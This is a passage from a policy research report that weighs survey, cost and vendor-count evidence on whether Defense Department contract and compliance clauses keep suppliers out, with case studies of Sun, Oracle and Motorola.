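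McCuin's complaint about the choice of companies is somewhat unfair, because he quotes GAO saying it also selected smaller companies outside the Fortune 500. His complaint about method is stronger, because if interviews tend to attract suppliers with grievances, two rounds of interviews will produce similar findings whether or not those grievances are typical.

The two lists are also less alike than McCuin suggests. Government-specific terms and intellectual property are among GAO's six main deterrents, but RAND's interviewees raised accounting rules and the loss of ideas much less often than poor communication and costly bids. Firm size is one plausible explanation. A firm with $150,000 of defense work rarely faces the heaviest clauses and mostly needs better communication from the government, while a large software company can afford a bidding department but has valuable code and a worldwide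 commercial business to protect.

### What Congress heard

The House Armed Services Committee created its Panel on Business Challenges within the Defense Industry in September 2011. By RAND's count, the panel held seven hearings and eight industry roundtables before it reported in March 2012.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Challenges to Doing Business with the Department of Defense* (2011) records the first hearing. Trey Hodgkins testified for TechAmerica, an association of about a thousand technology companies, some of which chose to stay out of the federal market entirely. He said that federal sales made up 5% or less of many technology companies' worldwide sales, which made it hard to justify accepting the government's conditions. He objected to how much companies had to disclose, to the spread of those requirements to subcontractors, and to attempts to give the government part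 ownership of a product after a minor investment. He also objected to waits of 24 months or more, when companies were used to product cycles of six months to a year. By his count, interim acquisition rules, which companies must obey immediately, rose from 8 in 2008 to 38 in 2010.

Hodgkins represented companies that wanted lighter rules, so he had every reason to stress them. Yet he called funding limitations a "far bigger problem" in bringing new technology into use at the department. He was speaking about moving products from development into service, which comes after the decision to enter the market.

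The hearing record contains no testimony from a company that had stayed out, though Hodgkins spoke for such companies. Another witness, Bradford Smith, ran a 250-person firm that had served federal agencies for 25 years. His main complaints were that agencies bundled work into enormous contracts and that his firm was too large for competitions reserved for small businesses. Both complaints concern who may compete, and deleting contract clauses would not resolve either.

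Representative Rick Larsen described a roundtable with about 20 businesses in his Washington State district. One participant had explained technical details to the department so that it could ask for proposals, and competitors then gained access to them. This is a content objection. Software companies raised much the same fear with the Section 809 Panel seven years later.

The House panel's final list had ten kinds of barrier, which RAND presents without ranking them. Most concerned communication, slow processes, difficult agencies and money for new technology. The barriers closest to contract terms were protection of intellectual property and limits on exports. RAND also compared the panel's list with four earlier reviews, published between 2003 and 2011. Of the five reviews, including the panel's, four cited cumbersome bidding, four cited poor communication, three cited the loss of intellectual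 property, and two cited the government's unique accounting rules.

### The defense industry's own survey

The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), whose member companies include large arms makers and small suppliers, surveys industry and government every year on the "vital signs" of the defense industry. Respondents can select several pressing issues from a list.

The latest results are in *Vital Signs 2026* (Stewart, 2026). Private-sector respondents most often cited complex and protracted procurement processes (66%), followed by federal budget processes (55%), the "burden and risk of compliance with government contracting requirements" (50%), and weak or unclear demand (48%). Stewart mentions a record number of respondents but gives neither the number nor the response rate, so it is unclear whether the two-point gap between compliance and demand is meaningful.

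The share of private-sector respondents who chose each issue has varied across three editions. The 2024 figures come from NDIA's *Vital Signs 2024*. The first three 2025 figures come from Heckmann's *Defense Industrial Base Continues to Face Headwinds, NDIA Report Says* (2025), and the fourth comes from Stewart.

| Issue | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex and protracted procurement | 70% | 64% | 66% |
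| Federal budget processes | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Supply chain problems | 47% | 54% | 39% |
| Burden and risk of compliance | 40% | 23% | 50% |

Stewart presents the rise in compliance concerns from 23% to 50% as one of two major changes since the previous year. The 23% figure needs checking because another of her figures for 2025 conflicts with Heckmann's. Stewart says 58% of private-sector respondents had supply chain concerns that year, but Heckmann gave 54% for that group and 58% for government employees. Stewart may have compared this year's industry answers with last year's government answers. If she made the same mistake with compliance, concern rose by less than she reports, perhaps from near the 40% of 2024.

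The 2024 edition describes its respondents in the most detail. Between October 18 and November 7, 2023, NDIA received 1,397 responses from its members and from government employees. Of these, 829 came from outside government, and just over half of that group worked for small businesses. NDIA does not give a response rate. Among private-sector respondents, the burden of compliance ranked fifth of nine named issues, and risk to intellectual property tied for last, at 26%.

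The survey also asked private-sector respondents how the government could make it easier for industry to work with the department. The top answer, at 65%, was a clear and consistent signal of demand through contracts, while 32% chose more flexible licenses for intellectual property. Although many of these suppliers disliked the compliance rules, 27% chose a risk-based approach to compliance and sourcing restrictions, which ranked eighth among ten suggested steps.

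NDIA's recommendations give special attention to one clause, the requirement to provide certified cost or pricing data. NDIA describes it as among the most cumbersome requirements for members of all sizes, and asks for a higher threshold or more freedom for contracting officers. Congress has since raised the threshold. NDIA based this recommendation on what members had told it, and did not report how many firms had turned down work because of the requirement.

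A year later, NDIA's *Vital Signs 2025 Report* (2025) listed compliance costs and worries about intellectual property as "significant barriers to entry and retention" for small and nontraditional companies. The survey, which drew on more than 1,200 respondents, asked about pressing issues for the industry as a whole, so the link to entry is NDIA's interpretation.

### MITRE's survey of the wider defense community

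MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the Pentagon, commissioned the *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), which included questions about nontraditional contractors. The polling firm Atomik Research surveyed 1,235 people online in March 2026. About half, 623, worked in the private sector. The rest were officers and officials, or worked for universities, think tanks and other nonprofits.

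Asked which factors "contribute most to the challenges faced by non-traditional contractors", 54% of respondents chose inflexible or complex processes, 34% chose the reliability of supply chains, and 33% chose cost-type contracts. Of MITRE's three published barriers, cost-type contracts are the closest to a contract term, because the government reimburses the supplier's costs and therefore wants to inspect its accounts. MITRE's *Breaking Barriers in Defense Acquisition* (2025), which surveyed 1,004 people in April 2025, found the same top three, with complexity at 57% and cost-type contracts at 36%.

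Most of these respondents were giving opinions about other people's concerns. An Air Force officer or a professor may understand fairly well what troubles a software startup, but counting such opinions measures conventional wisdom. Atomik also screened the 2025 respondents for familiarity with defense acquisition, which would have excluded most executives who had never considered the market.

The pooled percentages combine groups with very different experiences. In 2025, between 54% and 59% of executives at small and medium-sized businesses thought well of the system's speed, effectiveness and use of resources, compared with around 80% or higher in the other groups.

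In 2025, 76% of respondents thought that barriers were likely to discourage nontraditional contractors from taking part. In 2026, 77% thought that such contractors were likely to take part despite the barriers. These figures also do not show that the outlook improved, because MITRE changed the question and a company can be discouraged and bid anyway. Neither of the two questions printed beside the 2026 figure asks whether contractors are likely to take part.

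### Who answered, and where contract terms ranked

| Study | Sample | Who chose it | Already selling to the government? | Rank of contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee panel, 2011–2012 | Seven hearings and eight roundtables | The panel and those who took part | Many were; a trade group spoke for some that were not | No ranking |
| Cox and colleagues, 2014 | 16 of 141 firms; 3 of 19 officials | Random sample by RAND, then self-selection | Yes, all 16, in small amounts | Below the top four |
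| GAO, 2017 | 12 companies | GAO | Limited defense work | One of six areas, unranked |
| NDIA, 2024 | 829 private-sector and 568 government respondents | Self-selected NDIA members and officials | Mostly defense suppliers | Compliance fifth of nine; intellectual property tied for last |
| Stewart, 2026 | Number not given | As in 2024, presumably | Mostly defense suppliers | Compliance third |
| MITRE, 2026 | 1,235 people, 623 of them in the private sector | Atomik Research, by screening | Contractors and companies hoping to become contractors | Cost-type contracts third |

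The entries in the last column measure different things. NDIA's compliance category covers everything from audits to cybersecurity, while MITRE's covers a single type of contract. RAND's ranking reflects how often people raised a subject in conversation. The process complaints at the top of most lists also overlap with complaints about terms, because each added clause gives a bidder more to read and an official more to check. Contract terms may therefore matter somewhat more than their ranking suggests.

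### Problems with asking suppliers

The surveys mainly sample companies already in the market, but the claim being tested is about companies outside it. Suppose 200 companies sell to the Pentagon and half of them name compliance as a pressing problem. The survey result would be 50% whether the clauses had kept out 20 other companies or 2,000. A higher percentage would show that current suppliers were less happy, but it wouldn't show that the clauses had kept more companies out.

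It is hard to say which way this skews the answers. Companies that stayed have found the terms tolerable, so they may understate how badly the terms affect others. But they also know the clauses from experience, while companies that don't sell to the government may know them only by reputation.

A large sample does not correct for who chooses to respond. MITRE gives its survey a margin of error of three percentage points, which is what the standard formula yields for a random sample of about that size. The formula accounts for chance in who is drawn, but not for which people join an online panel, pass the screening and finish the questionnaire. RAND handled this better because it began with a random sample and compared the firms it interviewed with that sample. The two groups had similar revenue and contract values, although the interviewed firms had twice as many employees on average. But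 125 of the 141 firms did not take part, and it is unknown whether they were more or less annoyed with the department than the firms that did.

Incentives could also bias what companies and trade groups report. RAND promised its interviewees anonymity, which would have helped those afraid of offending a customer but would not have restrained anyone who wanted to exaggerate. NDIA and TechAmerica campaigned to change the rules they asked about or testified on. But their members' interests are mixed, because compliance costs also protect established contractors from new competitors.

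The most serious gap is that the researchers asked about barriers, challenges and pressing issues but did not publish estimates of the sales that the government or the suppliers lost. Researchers would learn more by asking companies whether they had declined to bid on a particular contract in the past year, which clause decided it, what the contract was worth and whether a higher price would have changed the decision. They would sample companies that make products the government buys, including those that have never registered to sell to it.

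### What still holds

Small suppliers interviewed by RAND and respondents to NDIA's surveys both complained more about how the government buys than about contract terms. Even if suppliers exaggerate all their complaints, that would not explain why they rank one above another, so the ordering is better evidence than any of the individual percentages. It is still uncertain, because RAND's interviews were short and the categories overlap.

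Some government employees, who have no sales to gain from lighter rules, made the same complaints. The three specialists who spoke to RAND said that learning the FAR was a long and costly task that fell entirely on the supplier. In NDIA's 2024 survey, 54% of government respondents chose complex procurement as a pressing issue and 28% the burden of compliance. Both figures were lower than industry's, but government respondents, like those from industry, chose procurement much more often than compliance.

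GAO (2025) repeated a modest version of the claim in a letter to Congress last September, describing the complexity and cost of government-unique terms as "one of multiple barriers" that nontraditional contractors had identified. The interviews and surveys support this version, but they do not show that the clauses are the main barrier or how many companies the clauses keep out.

The reasons companies give are also mostly about burden. When suppliers objected to the terms themselves, their concerns were control of their own ideas and freedom to sell abroad. None of GAO's six areas, and none of the nine issues named in NDIA's 2024 survey, covers objections to what the government planned to do with a product. In the NDIA survey, a supplier with that objection could only have ticked "other", which 12% of private-sector respondents did.

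## How much does compliance cost a supplier?

Suppliers in the surveys complained about compliance but rarely estimated its cost. Others have, and one figure from 1994, 18%, became a standard reference in debates over defense purchasing. It is based on estimates by managers at ten sites that already did defense work. Official estimates for newer security rules are more relevant to a software company, but they leave out much of what a newcomer would have to pay.

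### The 18% estimate

In 1994 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, asked for an estimate of what the department's regulation and oversight cost its contractors. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and a partner company, TASC, did the work from March to October and reported it in *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (Coopers & Lybrand, 1994). They studied ten contractor sites with $7.2 billion in military sales and interviewed about 1,000 people. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) describes the sites as a cross section of the industry by size, region, sector and share of commercial business.

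Ordinary accounts list salaries, benefits and supplies. They do not show what it costs to obey a rule. The team therefore broke each site's work down into activities and asked managers how the cost of each would change if best commercial practice replaced the department's rules and oversight. It added up the answers for each site and calculated:

regulatory cost premium = compliance cost ÷ value-added cost

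Value-added cost is the site's total cost, excluding profit, minus what it pays for materials and subcontracts. The 18% is a simple average, so a small site counts as much as a large one. For firms that worked only for the military, the figure was 22%.

The 18% premium applies only to a contractor's costs other than materials and subcontracts, but people often misquote this base. Suppose a contractor spends $100 million on a contract, including $60 million on materials and subcontracts. An 18% premium on the other $40 million is $7.2 million. *How to Save on Defense*, a think tank commentary from the Lexington Institute, treats the 18% as a share of contract value, which would make the premium at least $18 million here. The department could be paying more than $7.2 million, because the $60 million may include subcontractors' own compliance costs, but the contractor's own compliance cost is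 no more than $7.2 million.

The team identified more than 120 "cost drivers," meaning rules and oversight practices that raised costs. The ten largest made up about half of the premium.

| Requirement | Cost as % of value-added cost | Share of the whole premium |
|---|---|---|
| Military quality program standard | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Certified cost or pricing data | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Cost and schedule control system | 0.9% | 5.1% |
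| Government approval of design changes | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Requirements specific to one contract | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Daily dealings with auditors and inspectors | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Cost Accounting Standards | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Materials accounting system | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Standards for engineering drawings | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Administration of government property | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Abolishing even the most expensive of these would have saved a contractor less than 2% of its value-added cost. That fits the Section 809 Panel's view that the clauses matter collectively. Repealing a handful of rules could not have removed most of the burden, because more than 110 smaller items made up the other half.

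Most of the ten items would barely affect a company selling commercial software today. The department stopped applying the quality standard to new systems in February 1995. Commercial sales are exempt from the requirement to submit certified cost or pricing data, and such sales do not use the cost-reimbursement contracts that called for the cost and schedule system. Several other items concern drawings, materials and equipment that a software company does not have.

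Other estimates from the period were as high or higher. In GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994), officials at 12 companies estimated their added costs at 19% on average. Both this average and the earlier result come from company employees estimating their own burden, so they are stated evidence despite being numerical, and their similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears. Some studies' estimates reached 40% of the contract price, according to a Senate committee report reproduced in Wifcon's *Survey on the costs of regulatory compliance*.

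### What the department managed to save

In September 1994 the department set up a "reinvention laboratory" to identify oversight it could drop. Ten contractors took part, along with the department's auditors, contract managers and buying commands. GAO found that the contractors had identified about $119 million in savings by the end of 1995. Those savings equaled 1.2% of a value-added base of roughly $9.6 billion and were a small fraction of the estimated premium.

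The department objected that the work was unfinished and that drawing conclusions from it was "pure speculation." It cited one participant that had measured a premium of 9% and was aiming for annual savings of 5%. GAO replied that one contractor out of ten would give a distorted picture and that four of the ten were no longer pursuing ideas that would add much to the total.

GAO attributed part of the gap to Coopers & Lybrand's method, which, as the firm acknowledged, counted costs and ignored benefits. The laboratory found that some requirements made good business sense and that contractors would have imposed similar ones on themselves. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, would still inspect its parts without the military quality standard. The team had asked managers to compare the rules with best commercial practice, so their estimates should have left out the cost of such measures,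 but GAO's finding suggests that they did not subtract enough of it.

GAO's follow-up, *Acquisition Reform* (1997), reported that participants had little success with nine of the ten largest cost drivers and, by July 1996, had achieved only a small portion of the projected savings. Some requirements came from statutes or from regulators outside the department. Contractors and officials disagreed about the value of others. When a contractor had several customers, all of them had to approve a change.

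The 18% estimate overstated the burden where a contractor would do the work anyway, but where a statute or a reluctant customer blocked the change, the burden was real and remained. GAO did not report how much of the shortfall came from each. The 1.2% is therefore no better a measure of the burden, because it covers only what ten contractors thought they could remove in about fifteen months.

RAND's *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on Department of Defense Acquisition* later tested similar complaints inside the government by studying how much time staff in the department's program offices spent on compliance. Contrary to widespread perceptions, the staff did not spend inordinate time on it, and the study found no policy change that would save significant money. The staff were officials, not suppliers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any estimate from people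 who find a task tiresome.

### Proving that a product is commercial

A commercial seller is exempt from many of the costliest rules, but it may have to pay to prove that it qualifies. *Eliminating Requirements Imposed on Industry Where Costs Exceed Benefits* (Husband and Nicholls, 2015), a Defense Department study, asked twelve of the department's largest suppliers for examples of wasteful requirements. Only one supplier responded about commercial products. It described three cases in which the department challenged an item's commercial status after a department contracting officer had accepted it.

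The three disputes cost about $200,000, $45,000 and $140,000. The first took ten months to resolve and the second took five. The department conceded in all three that the item was commercial. It then asked for more pricing information in two, and in the third it added a right to audit the supplier's facility during the work.

For a technology company, these cases are more relevant than the 18% because they show what an exemption can cost to use. But they come from one large supplier that chose its own examples. Husband and Nicholls considered them too few for a general estimate and suggested studying commercially oriented companies and lower-tier suppliers instead.

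In the defense act for fiscal 2016, which also created the Section 809 Panel, Congress ordered a new survey of compliance costs among the contractors that received the most reimbursement under cost-type contracts. Those companies do the most government-specific accounting, so their answers would be weak evidence about the costs of a firm that sells software at a list price. The Senate committee behind the survey gave one example of savings, a military satellite program on which it said the government saved more than $150 million, with no loss of capability, after letting the contractor adopt more commercial practices.

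### Security certification

Cybersecurity rules are more likely to affect a software supplier than rules on drawings or materials. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a system for checking that contractors protect government information. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024), it applies when a contractor or subcontractor handles federal contract information, or the more sensitive "controlled unclassified information," on its own systems. The office, which represents small businesses' interests within the government, had filed a letter about their concerns with the proposed rule.

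The clause that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Where it applies, a contracting officer may not award a contract, exercise an option or extend the work unless the company has a current passing assessment under the CMMC program (Federal Register, 2024).

At Level 1, a company assesses itself every year against basic safeguards. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon estimated the cost at nearly $6,000 for a small company and about $4,000 for a larger one. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and requires an assessment every three years, by the company or an outside assessor.

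The Level 1 figures cover only the assessment. The Pentagon left out the cost of putting the Level 1 and Level 2 security measures in place because it reasoned that contractors should already have paid it under earlier rules. That is reasonable when estimating what the new rule adds for an established contractor. But a company that has never sold to the government may have met none of the earlier rules, so it would have to pay for the security measures too. The official estimate therefore omits what is probably the larger part of the cost for the companies that the rules might deter.

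*Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, by the consulting firm BDO, cites government projections that the rule will affect 1,104 small entities in the first year and 229,818 by the fourth. If each of those 229,818 did only the Level 1 self-assessment, it would pay $6,000 a year, which is a less serious barrier than the combined total of about $1.4 billion a year can suggest.

Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt from certification, so a company that sells the Pentagon its standard software may never need it. The company could lose the exemption if it agrees to adapt the product. This gives a supplier a reason to keep selling its standard product but refuse to customize it, which is the kind of deterrence Greenwalt and Levine described.

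Cloud suppliers generally face a separate review under FedRAMP, the federal security authorization for cloud services, which the GSA has been redesigning since 2025. Several agencies can rely on the same authorization, so the initial cost is less of a burden for a provider that sells to many agencies than for one with a single federal customer.

### The same cost for a small and a large seller

The entry model in the first section treated part of the cost of compliance as fixed. The table below treats two of the real figures as fixed costs: the $6,000 estimate for a small company's Level 1 self-assessment and the $200,000 dispute over commercial status. The lowest sales figure, $150,000, is the median value of defense contracts among the small suppliers RAND interviewed for its 2014 study.

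| Annual federal sales | $6,000 self-assessment as share of sales | $200,000 dispute as share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 4% | 133% |
| $1 million | 0.6% | 20% |
| $10 million | 0.06% | 2% |
| $100 million | 0.006% | 0.2% |

The self-assessment alone should deter very few companies, because a supplier with a 30% profit margin recovers the $6,000 cost from $20,000 of sales. To recover the $200,000 cost of the dispute, it would need about $667,000 of sales, more than four times what the median firm in RAND's sample sold to the department. The median firm would probably not spend that much on a dispute. It might drop the sale or accept the heavier terms, and in either case the cost of the dispute would not appear in a study of compliance spending.

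An average hides this difference. If two companies each pay $6,000 for the assessment, and one has $150,000 in federal sales while the other has $100 million, together they spend 0.012% of their sales on it. That is fairly close to the larger company's share, but the smaller company spends 4% of its sales, more than 300 times the average.

### From cost to deterrence

Even an accurate measure of compliance costs would not show how many suppliers the rules keep away, because the cost studies, like the surveys, cover companies already in the market. Suppose a new rule would cost half of all suppliers 5% of their sales and the other half 40%, and everyone in the second group leaves. A study of the remaining firms would find a cost of 5% and miss the higher cost that drove the others out.

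The error can also be in the opposite direction. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for much of the accounting and reporting it demands, so a weapons maker with a 22% premium may have little reason to leave. A software company that sells at a fixed price has to cover its compliance costs from its margin unless the buyer accepts a higher price, so a much smaller burden could keep it out.

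## Do companies actually leave or stay out?

The number of companies with defense contracts fell sharply between 2011 and 2020, but the counts do not show how much of the decline was due to contract clauses. In the best-known cases where a company balked at a clause, the government still got its products by another route. When the government imposed two disputed clauses on thousands of existing suppliers in 2020 and 2021, most of the suppliers signed.

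### Fewer vendors, more money

GAO's *Small Business Contracting* (2021) reports that the number of small businesses receiving Defense Department contract awards fell 43%, from 42,723 in fiscal 2011 to 24,296 in fiscal 2020. Yet the department committed $80.5 billion to small businesses in 2020, more than in any other year of the decade after adjusting for inflation. Federal News Network's *Industrial base challenges pose risks for national security* (2022) puts the increase since 2011 at about 15%, so the average small vendor received roughly twice as much in 2020 as in 2011.

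The number of larger businesses fell slightly faster than the number of small ones, by an average of 7.3% a year compared with 6%. A fixed compliance cost should drive out small sellers first, so this is some evidence against compliance as the main cause. Compliance could still be the main cause, though, because GAO's "larger" group includes big companies with only a small defense contract, which would also find a fixed cost hard to justify.

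GAO also counted new entrants, which it defined as small businesses that had a defense contract action but none in the previous five years. It reported their number and their share of all small contractors. The last column shows the approximate total of small contractors, calculated by dividing the number of new entrants by their share.

| Fiscal year | New entrants | Share of small contractors | Money committed to new entrants | Implied number of small contractors |
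|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,083 | 14.6% | $2.02 billion | 48,500 |
| 2017 | 6,709 | 14.2% | $1.79 billion | 47,200 |
| 2018 | 6,212 | 13.8% | $2.12 billion | 45,000 |
| 2019 | 5,523 | 13.1% | $2.13 billion | 42,200 |
| 2020 | 5,526 | 13.9% | $3.30 billion | 39,800 |

The implied total for 2020 is far above the 24,296 firms that received awards that year, probably because a "contract action" includes a change to an existing contract, so the table also counts firms that won nothing new. Both counts fell, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other would give a badly wrong picture of the trend.

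The drop in new entrants explains at most about half of the fall in the table. If entry had stayed at its 2016 level, about 4,400 more firms would have entered over the next four years, but the total fell by about 8,700. Suppliers would still have left faster than new ones replaced them. Those that left had already accepted federal terms at least once, but the clauses could still explain some departures, particularly where the terms had become more demanding or a firm's federal sales had shrunk.

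### Other reasons for the fall

Budget cuts probably explain part of the decline before 2015. Between 2011 and 2015, the department's spending on small businesses fell by an average of 4% a year and its spending on larger ones by 9%. Spending then recovered, growing 7% a year for small businesses and 8% for larger ones, but the number of small contractors kept falling.

The government was also buying in larger lots. Since 2005 the White House budget office has encouraged agencies to combine their purchases of common goods and services, and since 2016 it has done so through a program called category management. Defense officials and small-business executives told GAO that the program reduces opportunities for small firms, which struggle to take part in large government-wide contracts. If an agency combines ten $1 million contracts, each held by a different vendor, into one $10 million contract,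 nine vendors disappear from the data even though no clause has changed.

Similarly, when one supplier buys another, the number of vendors can fall by one even if the government can still buy everything both companies sold.

Some companies drop out of the count while still supplying the department. GAO's data cover prime contracts, so they miss any firm that becomes a subcontractor or starts selling through a reseller. They also leave out other transaction agreements (OTAs) and purchases too small for the reporting system. Leaving out OTAs is a problem here because a company that dislikes the standard clauses has good reason to prefer an OTA, and switching to OTAs would look like an exit.

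Civilian agencies appear to have lost suppliers too. Across the government, about 40% fewer small businesses fulfilled federal contracts in 2020 than in 2010, according to Bay Area Equity Atlas' *Fewer and Fewer Small Businesses Are Getting Federal Contracts*. This figure overlaps heavily with GAO's because the Defense Department accounts for more than half of federal spending on small businesses. But the government-wide fall would probably have been smaller if only defense had lost suppliers. The defense supplement's extra clauses therefore probably don't fully explain the decline.

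The people GAO interviewed said the department was difficult to work with. They described unpredictable delays in awards, security clearances and payments, and said many businesses preferred private customers. Several also cited the new cybersecurity certification, but it can explain little of a decline measured up to 2020 because the department did not plan to start phasing it in until fiscal 2021.

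GAO called these "potential factors" and did not estimate how many companies left because of each one. The five small-business representatives it interviewed came from a list supplied by NDIA, which campaigns for lighter rules. None of these vendor counts separates the effect of clauses from other causes. A researcher could try to isolate that effect by comparing markets that gained many clauses with markets that gained few, within the same agency and over the same years.

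### How long newcomers last

If federal terms were unusually burdensome, new suppliers might leave unusually quickly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, followed six samples of companies new to the federal market. About 40% had left after three years, 50% to 60% after five, and about 80% after ten.

The survival rates behind those losses are similar to those other studies have found for new entrants in other sectors, according to Defense Daily's *Study finds small businesses entering federal market primes remains low since 2013*. Inside Defense's *CSIS: Fewer vendors entered federal contracting from 2007-2013* reports that small newcomers outlasted larger ones across all federal agencies in the samples from 2001 to 2004. At the Defense Department, larger newcomers did better in the 2002 and 2003 samples and small ones did better in 2004 and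 2005. If compliance costs were forcing companies out soon after they arrived, small companies should have fared worse more consistently.

Survival rates are a poor test of whether clauses deter companies from bidding. These samples include only companies that have won a contract, so they omit any that read the terms and never bid. By the time a company wins a contract, it has also paid much of the fixed cost of compliance.

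The number of entrants is more relevant to that question. GAO reports that CSIS found the number of small businesses newly contracting with the Defense Department peaked in fiscal 2004 and 2005, then declined through 2016. The list of commercial clauses was much longer in 2017 than in 1995, so the decline is consistent with deterrence. But nobody has published a yearly count of clauses to compare with the yearly number of entrants, and the budget cuts and larger contracts in the same period may also have contributed to the decline.

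### Sun and Oracle leave the GSA Schedule

The clearest recorded cases of technology companies leaving involve the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that federal agencies can order from, run by the government's central buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA). Vendors traditionally had to disclose the discounts they gave other customers. A price reduction clause then required them to lower the government's price if they gave certain customers a better deal.

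GSA acknowledged to Federal News Network that this was complex, because a vendor had to track its GSA prices against those for all its commercial customers and control all its commercial sales. One salesperson's unauthorized discount could put a company in breach. If the company had also made a false claim or disclosure, it could be sued under the False Claims Act.

Sun Microsystems, which made servers and software, had trouble with these terms for years. In 2005 a routine audit found that it gave some commercial customers better discounts than it gave the government, according to sources cited in Nextgov's *Sun narrowly escapes GSA delisting* (2005). GSA told 14 resellers that they would lose permission to offer Sun's products, but relented when Sun cut some prices. Washington Technology's *Sun withdraws from GSA Schedule* (2007) reports that Senator Charles Grassley pressed both GSA and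 Sun in 2007 over allegations that Sun was not giving the government its lowest prices, and that Sun canceled its contract effective October 12.

Sun did not leave the federal market. It said it would remain a federal contractor, according to Nextgov's *Sun pulls out of GSA schedules contract* (2007). Many of its resellers could keep offering its products through their own Schedule contracts. A procurement lawyer quoted in Washington Technology's *A contest of wills* (2007) said only some of those contracts required the same pricing data that Sun would have had to provide. Sun could therefore avoid some of the disclosure while its products remained available through the Schedules.

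Sun also had relatively little to lose, because it was not among the 140 largest technology vendors on the Schedule in fiscal 2006, according to Nextgov's *Sun cancels its GSA schedule* (2007). Investigators were already examining its prices, so it is hard to tell whether Sun objected to the clause itself or to the consequences of allegedly breaking it.

Oracle's first departure came in April 2012, when GSA canceled the company's technology contract. GSA gave few details, but a spokeswoman said Oracle had not met the contract's terms, according to Nextgov's *GSA kills Oracle contract* (2012). Oracle had already agreed to pay $199.5 million to settle a False Claims Act case over a Schedule contract signed in 1998, the largest such settlement GSA had obtained, according to the Justice Department's *Oracle Agrees to Pay U.S. $199.5 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*. Agencies could still buy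 Oracle software from resellers, according to Nextgov's *GSA's Oracle cancellation still a mystery* (2012).

In 2016 Oracle did withdraw, and this time it also stopped selling through resellers on the Schedule. Unnamed sources told Federal News Network that the reasons were the compliance requirements, the threat of False Claims Act suits and a new rule requiring vendors to report transaction data. They also pointed to a 2015 case in which the software maker VMware and its reseller Carahsoft agreed to pay $75.5 million over their pricing. One consultant took that case to mean resellers no longer shielded manufacturers from liability. Oracle declined to comment, and *Oracle FSS withdrawal highlights increasing contractor woes* (2016) says only that compliance was "purportedly" one of Oracle's key reasons.

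Oracle's withdrawal is better evidence of deterrence than Sun's because Oracle also gave up the reseller route. But it could still sell through an Army purchasing program and software agreements with the Defense Department. Federal News Network estimated that federal sales would be about 6% of Oracle's revenue even if resellers brought in $2 billion.

An unnamed industry source told Federal News Network that a former employer had deliberately kept its Schedule sales low for much the same reasons. "Why do business with somebody who is litigious when you have 10 other choices," the source asked. A company that does this still appears in GSA's catalogue and in every count of vendors, so its avoidance of the clause would not show up in the official data.

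In the entry model from the first section, the Schedule carried a high expected liability (L), and companies could earn much of the same federal revenue through other contract routes with a lower L. Companies can avoid a clause more easily when it applies to only one of several routes. If every agency had used the price reduction clause, Sun and Oracle would have had to accept it or give up federal sales, and their behavior does not show which they would have chosen.

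Oracle has since returned to dealing directly with GSA. In July 2025 the two announced an agreement that offered agencies a 75% discount on some Oracle software, according to GSA (2025). Less than two weeks earlier, GSA had made transaction reporting mandatory across the Schedule and dropped the older pricing disclosures, as described in a GSA filing. Oracle's new deal therefore came just after GSA ended one requirement that had reportedly driven the company away and extended another.

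### The Motorola radios

The most famous story of a contract clause blocking a sale comes from the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War. The Air Force urgently wanted 6,000 commercial radios from Motorola, but the two sides could not agree on a contract, so the Japanese government bought the radios and donated them to the Air Force.

President Clinton told the story on October 26, 1993, while promoting his procurement reforms. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President in Reinventing Government Announcement* (1993), he said that Motorola's commercial unit lacked the record-keeping systems needed to show that the Pentagon was getting the lowest available price. He then introduced Lieutenant Colonel Brad Orton to describe how Japan had solved the problem, but the transcript ends before Orton speaks.

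Later accounts disagree about which rule was the obstacle and whether it could have been waived. A Washington Post report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993) says that the obstacle was federal cost-accounting rules and that the Air Force chose not to spend time seeking a waiver. The Christian Science Monitor's *White House Launches `First Wave' of Reform* says that the obstacle was the cost and price data the Pentagon required and that nobody at the Pentagon would approve a waiver. The Washington Times (2012) calls the episode a "canonical tale" and says that no one in the Pentagon had the power to waive the lowest-price requirement.

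These differences affect what lesson the case supports. If the Air Force could have sought a waiver and did not, the problem was partly time and officials' caution, but if the law allowed no waiver, only Congress could have fixed it. The administration also had a bill to pass and told the story more than once, as Washington Technology's *A Modest Proposal* (1994) notes. When Clinton retold it a year later, he mentioned only "inane regulations" and the money and effort needed to comply (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

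All the versions agree that Motorola would not or could not sell to the Air Force under federal terms, but sold the same radios to Japan for the Air Force to use. Motorola evidently objected to the burden of providing records, which Japan did not ask for, rather than to the military using its radios. Commercial products are now exempt from certified cost or pricing data requirements, so if that was the rule at issue, it should not block a similar purchase today.

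In the same speech, Clinton also claimed that five of the ten largest American semiconductor producers refused defense business because of the government's burdens and special requirements. He did not name the companies or give a source.

### Two clauses imposed over objections

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 targeted equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. Its second part, which took effect on August 13, 2020, barred agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment. The ban covered a contractor's everyday business, including its commercial and overseas operations (FCW, *Deadline looms for contractors to ditch banned Chinese equipment*, 2020). This makes Section 889 more relevant than most clauses to AI safety conditions, which could also govern how a developer runs its whole business.

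Contractors large and small worried about how little time they had to comply. The government published the rule only a month before it took effect, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment takes effect for contractors*.

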